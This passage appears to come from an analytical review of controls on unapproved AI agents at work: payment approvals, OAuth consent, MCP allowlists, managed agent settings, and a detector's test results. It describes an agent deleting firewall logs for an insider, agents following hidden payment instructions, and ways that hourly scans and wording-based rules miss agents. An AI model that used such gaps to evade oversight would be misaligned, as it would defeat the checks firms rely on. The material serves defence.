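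Varying the assumed quarter between 0.15 and 0.40 and changing the weights in an overall score never changed the ranking of the levels. The paper explains that the model's structure guarantees this. These tests provide no evidence about prohibition, since none of the changes gives it any controls.

A firm that enforces its ban uses technical controls. Bello and Hastings count website blocking as a technical control in their discussion of Community Bank, which they say blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data after its incident. If a firm enforced a ban with four of the seven families of controls, their formula would give a gap of 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 4/7), or about 0.37. That is smaller than the 0.47 at Level 3, where employees have approved ways to use AI.

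The formula isn't evidence for approved tools either. Level 3 adds approved workflows and training as well as technical controls, but Bello and Hastings chose not to quantify rules, training or culture because they had no sound way to measure them. The whole improvement from 0.77 to 0.47 therefore comes from the three control families. The calculation also omits the number of people using AI and the loss from each, so it can't represent people obeying or evading a ban.

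Bello and Hastings describe their model as directional, not empirical, and say that it needs testing. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the results "demonstrated" that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline. This view is common in the field. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite several papers arguing that restrictive rules encourage informal use. The view may be right about unenforced bans, but in the exposure formula that would mean such a ban leaves the share of unapproved users unchanged, and someone would have to measure that share.

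Bello and Hastings propose a laboratory test with a local model, a simulated store of company documents and scripted employees. It would record how much data gets out under different controls, which could replace their assumed figures for how well each control stops a leak. But researchers would script whether each employee obeys a ban, so the share of real employees who would defy one would still be an assumption.

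## How restrictions can hold without relying on employees

A firm can limit what unapproved agents do without knowing how many employees run them. An agent on a clerk's laptop acts with her access rights, so it can do roughly what she can. If the payments system blocks her from sending £20,000 to a new payee on her own, her agent can't send it either, whether the firm approved the agent, banned it or doesn't know about it. In the exposure formula, this limit lowers the loss per unapproved agent, even if the number of users stays the same.

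But firms set most of these limits for people, and an agent works much faster. A clerk who is allowed to look up any customer might open fifty records a day, while her agent could copy fifty thousand in an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents. For customer records, a daily cap on lookups may protect the firm better than a rule about who can access them.

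### Fewer standing privileges

A standing privilege is a right that an account holds even when its owner doesn't need it. Suppose 40 people at a firm can make payments, but only 6 of them do so in a normal week. If the firm removes the right from the other 34, their agents can't make payments either, and the firm doesn't have to find those agents first. Removing administrator rights on laptops helps in the same way. Canale and Soulis recommend it partly because an employee with those rights can switch off their detector.

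This control doesn't restrict the six people who still make payments, who are probably also the ones who most want an agent that pays. It also doesn't limit an approved agent that has its own account. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a firm lets a software-update agent write to files across the whole system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes logs that the insider could not have deleted directly.

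Restricting employees' rights can disrupt ordinary work, such as when an employee covering for a sick colleague can't release the payroll. The agencies suggest limiting rights to exact resources, operations and periods, so the firm could give her the payroll right for one afternoon, though any agent running under her account would have it too. If she has to wait two days for the right, she may borrow a colleague's login, which leaves the firm worse off than before.

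### A second person for payments and deletions

When employees must keep a dangerous permission, such as making payments, the payments system can require one person to enter a payment and another to release it. An agent using a clerk's account can then only request a payment, even if it follows a hidden instruction to send money, because the account can't release payments.

But the approver may also run an agent. If one employee in ten had an agent that could act in the payments system, and people chose their tools independently, both people would have such an agent in 1 per cent of pairs. Colleagues recommend tools to each other, so the real share is probably higher. For the largest payments, the bank could ask the approver for a confirmation that software on her laptop can't give, as Stein suggested, though she may still believe a false invoice.

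A firm can reduce the time spent on checks by having a second person check only large payments and payments to new payees. If 6 of the accounts department's 60 daily payments need a check, checking takes six minutes a day instead of an hour. The system also needs a limit on the daily total, since ten payments of £4,900 do as much damage as one of £49,000.

Deletions allow a less burdensome safeguard. The system can keep deleted records for a month before destroying them, which also helps employees who delete something by mistake. For logs and audit records, the agencies want the system to hold every deletion request until a person approves it. They also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, though this check is weaker if the agents share a model.

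### Administrator consent for OAuth grants

An outside service can't use an OAuth grant until somebody consents to it. If the firm requires an administrator's consent, an employee who tries to connect an agent to her mailbox can only send a request. In the workflow that Tenable's *Ensure the admin consent workflow is enabled* describes, the request goes by email to reviewers the firm has designated, one of them decides, and the employee receives the decision.

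Microsoft has been tightening its defaults in stages. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) reported a notice of 17 June 2025 about blocking employees from giving outside applications access to files and sites. The default policy for new customers, described in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, also stops employees from giving most outside applications access to their mail, calendars, chats or online meetings on their own. Six popular mail programs are exempt. In 2026, Microsoft announced that it would add contacts and tasks to the restrictions. These mostly cover reading and changing data, so a firm should check separately which applications may send mail.

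Many firms may not have these protections. Microsoft exempted customers with custom consent settings from the 2025 change, so a firm that chose loose settings years ago may still have them. According to Microsoft, stricter settings apply only to future consents. An application that already has access keeps it, so a firm that tightened its settings after the Vercel breach would still have to review old grants and revoke the dangerous ones.

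Administrator consent doesn't stop an agent that works in the employee's own browser session, because that agent needs no grant of access. It also depends on the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer can make the same mistake as an employee, such as letting a presentation tool read a whole mailbox, and the reviewer's approval carries more authority. But Microsoft lets administrators keep an approval narrow by consenting on behalf of a single user or limiting the approved application to assigned users.

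Reviewing forty requests a week at fifteen minutes each would take ten hours, and every applicant has to wait. Google Workspace administrators can decide once for everyone by marking an application as trusted, limited, restricted to specific Google data or blocked. Blocking all outside applications would take less work, but the reseller Revolgy points out that staff then can't use their Google accounts to sign in to other websites. The firm would probably hear complaints from people who had never used an agent.

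### Allowlists for applications and MCP servers

With an application allowlist, the operating system refuses to run any program that isn't on the list. This can keep OpenClaw off a clerk's laptop even if she has never read the firm's policy. It is less effective on a programmer's laptop, because the list has to include general tools such as Python, which in effect allows agents written in Python. Programmers also try new tools often, and they would have to request each one and wait for approval.

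An approved agent needs a separate list of permitted MCP servers. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users connect any server by default, but administrators can restrict them to a list or deploy a fixed set that users can't add to. GitHub announced similar lists for Copilot, its coding assistant, in August (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026).

Both companies warn administrators not to rely on a server's name, because users choose it and can call any server "github". The list should instead identify each server by its address or the exact command that starts it. The agencies add that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, so an honest employee can also pick the wrong server.

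Even a correct address doesn't show what a server does. A permitted payments server can still make payments, and its maker can change it after the review. The agencies therefore want firms to approve particular versions and keep checking them. Cline, which makes a coding agent, advises most organisations to use an allowlist instead of blocking all local servers. It also tells them to read each server's source code, assess its permissions and data access, and check that somebody maintains it. If each review takes three hours, a team that wants twenty servers needs sixty hours before it can start.

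The lists also have gaps inside the approved products. GitHub blocks a configuration it can't verify, but only the Copilot app, its command-line version and VS Code enforce the lists so far. In Claude Code, a user can extend the list from her own settings unless an administrator locks it. The allowlist also doesn't apply to some built-in servers, including the one that lets Claude operate Chrome. To keep Claude out of its payments website, a firm that uses only an allowlist has to block that server separately.

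### Centrally managed agent settings

An administrator can also lock the agent's own settings, which limits permission creep. In Claude Code, managed settings can forbid particular actions, stop users from bypassing permission prompts, and make the agent ignore any permission rules that users write. An employee in a hurry then can't avoid the prompts by giving the agent permanent access to every command.

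Anthropic can send these settings to each copy of Claude Code from its servers, or the firm can install them on the laptops it manages. Installed settings are safer because the operating system can stop the user from editing them. When the settings come from Anthropic's servers, a session on a new machine can start shortly before the restrictions arrive and may continue without them if the download fails.

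A firm can close this gap by setting Claude Code not to start until it has downloaded current settings, but then nobody can start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Settings from Anthropic's servers also apply to everyone in the organisation, so a rule strict enough for the accounts department may hinder programmers. GitHub lets administrators mark its server lists as overridable, so individual teams can define their own.

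Another weakness of rules about commands is that they match a command's wording, and the same action can be worded in several ways. Anthropic recommends network restrictions where enforcement shouldn't depend on wording. These settings also control only Claude Code. If an employee finds them too strict and installs a different agent, they no longer affect her work, but the payments system still requires a second person.

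### Why behaviour alone can't identify an agent

Even with all of these controls, a firm may not know which agents its employees run. It needs to know so that it can remove dangerous ones and find out what their users needed but didn't have. Security software usually recognises unfamiliar programs by what they do, and agents seem to have a distinctive pattern of staying connected to a remote service and running commands on the computer.

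Ordinary automation can behave like an AI agent. When a programmer installs a software package, the installer downloads files over an encrypted connection and often runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis describe an extreme case, which they call a behavioural twin. If a script that contacts a language model and runs commands is pointed at a package index instead of the model, it becomes an ordinary automation script, but it starts the same programs and connects at the same times as the agent did.

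A detector that looks only at behaviour must give the same answer for an AI agent and a script that behave identically, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, and it holds only when the behaviour is exactly the same. A real agent might differ from a script in ways a better detector could use, such as how a model's answer arrives piece by piece. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules and left such features to future work.

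Their own program, Agent Detector, also looks at identity. It has a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for services that agents contact. To find home-made agents, it mainly looks for a process that is connected to a model and has started a command shell or interpreter. It also reads the other traces that agents leave on a computer.

### What the test bench found

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop, which the first author uses for development. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that contacted a real or simulated service and mostly ran harmless commands, but no model chose the agents' actions. They also tested three AI components that weren't agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five common programming tasks, and an ordinary script that had inherited an AI-related setting. They repeated everything five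 times with a standard user's rights and counted what each detector found in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components reported (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for script interpreters | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. The list of program names matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a commercial product. On the same laptop, Agent Detector also reported the real AI tools the researchers expected to find.

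The perfect score overstates how well the detector would do in an office. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the bench with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. They had also used the bench to correct the detector. An earlier version wrongly flagged one harmless workload and the next missed four agents, so those five cases are no longer independent tests of the detector.

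Nine harmless workloads are also too few to estimate false alarms. Even if they were a random sample of office software, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about a third. A rate of just 1 per cent could cause trouble. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 laptops ran an unapproved agent and the detector found all 20, it would also flag about ten of the other 980, so one notice in three would go to an innocent employee.

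Timing is the detector's main weakness. In the bench tests, it scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but in normal use it scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis ran one synthetic agent that connected to its model only intermittently. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals and found it in 15 scans (38 per cent). If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of finding such an agent, the detector would have about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.625^8) of finding it at least once in an eight-hour day. If the agent worked for only five minutes a day, the chance of finding it on any one day would be about 3 per cent (5/60 × 0.375).

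That agent used a provider with its own internet addresses. When a provider shares addresses with unrelated services, the detector could recognise a connection for at most about five minutes after it opened, so an hourly scan would usually miss it. The detector can also miss agents that run in separate environments on the laptop or reach a model through a service missing from its catalogue. It does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud or on personal devices.

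Commercial products are easier to find. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint now looks for named agents on work computers, but Canale and Soulis found nothing in its documentation about detecting agents that aren't products.

### Informing employees instead of blocking

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window but doesn't stop the agent. The window lists the tools found, explains that an agent can read files, run commands and send data outside, and links to the firm's policy. The employee has to tick a box and accept the notice. Accepting doesn't exempt her from the policy, so the window returns after every scan until the detector no longer finds the agent.

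Canale and Soulis chose this design because they think most users act in good faith and may not know the rule. Firms also already have software that blocks programs. They also argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices and other places the firm can't see. They don't provide measurements to support this, and in the Danish survey far fewer people had used chatbots under a ban.

A notice is enough for an agent that drafts emails, since a short delay before the employee removes the agent probably does little harm. But if an agent can make payments, the notice may appear nearly an hour after the money has gone. Limits in the payments system make it safer to notify employees instead of blocking the agent, because the firm no longer depends on them reading the notice in time. Without those limits, the firm has a stronger reason to block the agent.

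Repeated notices may also stop working. An employee who leaves her agent installed could see the window eight times a day, or about 160 times a month. People who approved many of Claude Code's prompts became worse at noticing dangerous ones. Canale and Soulis expect organisations to want fewer repetitions, but haven't tested how employees respond. The acceptance record also doesn't prove that the employee read the notice, only that something running under her account accepted it.

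An early version of the notice told employees that they remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer. Canale and Soulis removed the sentence because it might misstate the law. In France, for example, an employee's liability towards her employer is limited, and the employer is liable to outsiders for what she does at work.

### What a detector reveals about employees

Agent Detector records which tools it finds. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of documents, and it masks passwords and keys before storing anything. But it scans every hour, so its records form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. A manager could use that timeline to judge how hard somebody works, which has nothing to do with security.

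The timeline would also be unreliable for that purpose. On the test laptop, the detector listed two background services as active even though they run whether or not anyone uses the application. Before installing the detector, a firm should decide how long to keep the records and who may see them. Reporting only tool names to managers doesn't make the data anonymous, since a laptop usually belongs to one person.

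European law limits this monitoring. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer would normally justify it by a legitimate interest in protecting its systems rather than by consent, which employees can rarely refuse freely. An employee who clicks "I accept" on the notice therefore confirms receiving the information but does not legally consent to the monitoring. Canale and Soulis advise firms to assume they need a formal assessment of the risks to employees' rights.

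French employers must also tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them, and those with at least fifty employees must consult the works council. A firm can first run Agent Detector without showing notices, to measure false alarms, but it can't keep the monitoring secret. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for less intrusive means.

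A firm can rely less on employees by putting limits in the systems that agents reach. For example, requiring a second person to approve payments protects the firm's money without recording which programs a clerk runs. If that limit already works, preventing fraud is a weak reason on its own to scan every laptop each hour. Preventing leaks is a better reason, because an agent can leak any document its user is allowed to read, and payment approval does not prevent that.

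### Removing tools faster than they multiply

Detection also matters because agents can leave new unapproved tools behind. In Canale and Soulis's growth model, r, the rate at which existing tools produce more, is the product of two quantities: φ, the share of tools that are themselves agents, and σ, the number of new tools each of those creates per month. Written out in full, next month's total is

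X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

As before, X is the number of unapproved tools, δ is the share that disappears each month, and ρ is the number that each of the A users creates. X grows without limit if σφ is larger than δ. For example, σφ would be 0.10 if one tool in five were an agent and each agent made a new tool every two months.

The first two rows below are Canale and Soulis's example. The other rows change one or more of its values. The totals assume that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent.

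| Removed each month (δ) | Made by existing tools (σφ) | Made per employee (ρ) | Where the total settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | Grows without limit |
| 15% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 per employee |
| 5% | 10% | 0.25 | Still grows without limit |
| 15% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 per employee |
| 15% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 per employee |

Halving the number of tools that employees create delays the growth but can't stop it while σφ is larger than δ. To stop it, a firm has to remove tools faster or keep existing tools from making more. An allowlist could lower both σ and ρ by stopping new tools from running, and a rule against automations that call a model could lower φ. Even with a removal rate of 15 per cent, the total in the example settles at ten times its level without agents.

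Finding a tool doesn't remove it. Suppose employees abandon 5 per cent of their tools each month without prompting. Monthly removal would rise to 15 per cent if the detector found half of the tools and employees deleted a fifth of those when notified. If they ignored the notices and kept the tools, removal would stay at 5 per cent however good the detector was.

Agent Detector would also miss many of the tools in the model. If an agent writes a script that compiles a weekly report without calling an AI model, the detector is designed not to flag it, because the script looks like any other automation. A firm that wants to remove such scripts also needs an inventory of scheduled tasks.

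Nobody appears to have measured σ, so no firm can yet tell which row of the table describes it. A firm could start by recording what created each new script, scheduled task and MCP server. If 200 of its unapproved tools were agents, and they created 10 new tools in a month without a person asking, σ would be 0.05. At that rate, removing just over 5 per cent of its unapproved tools a month would prevent unlimited growth, even if every one of them were an agent. The estimate of σ would be too low if the inventory missed tools that agents had made, and too high if it missed some of the agents.
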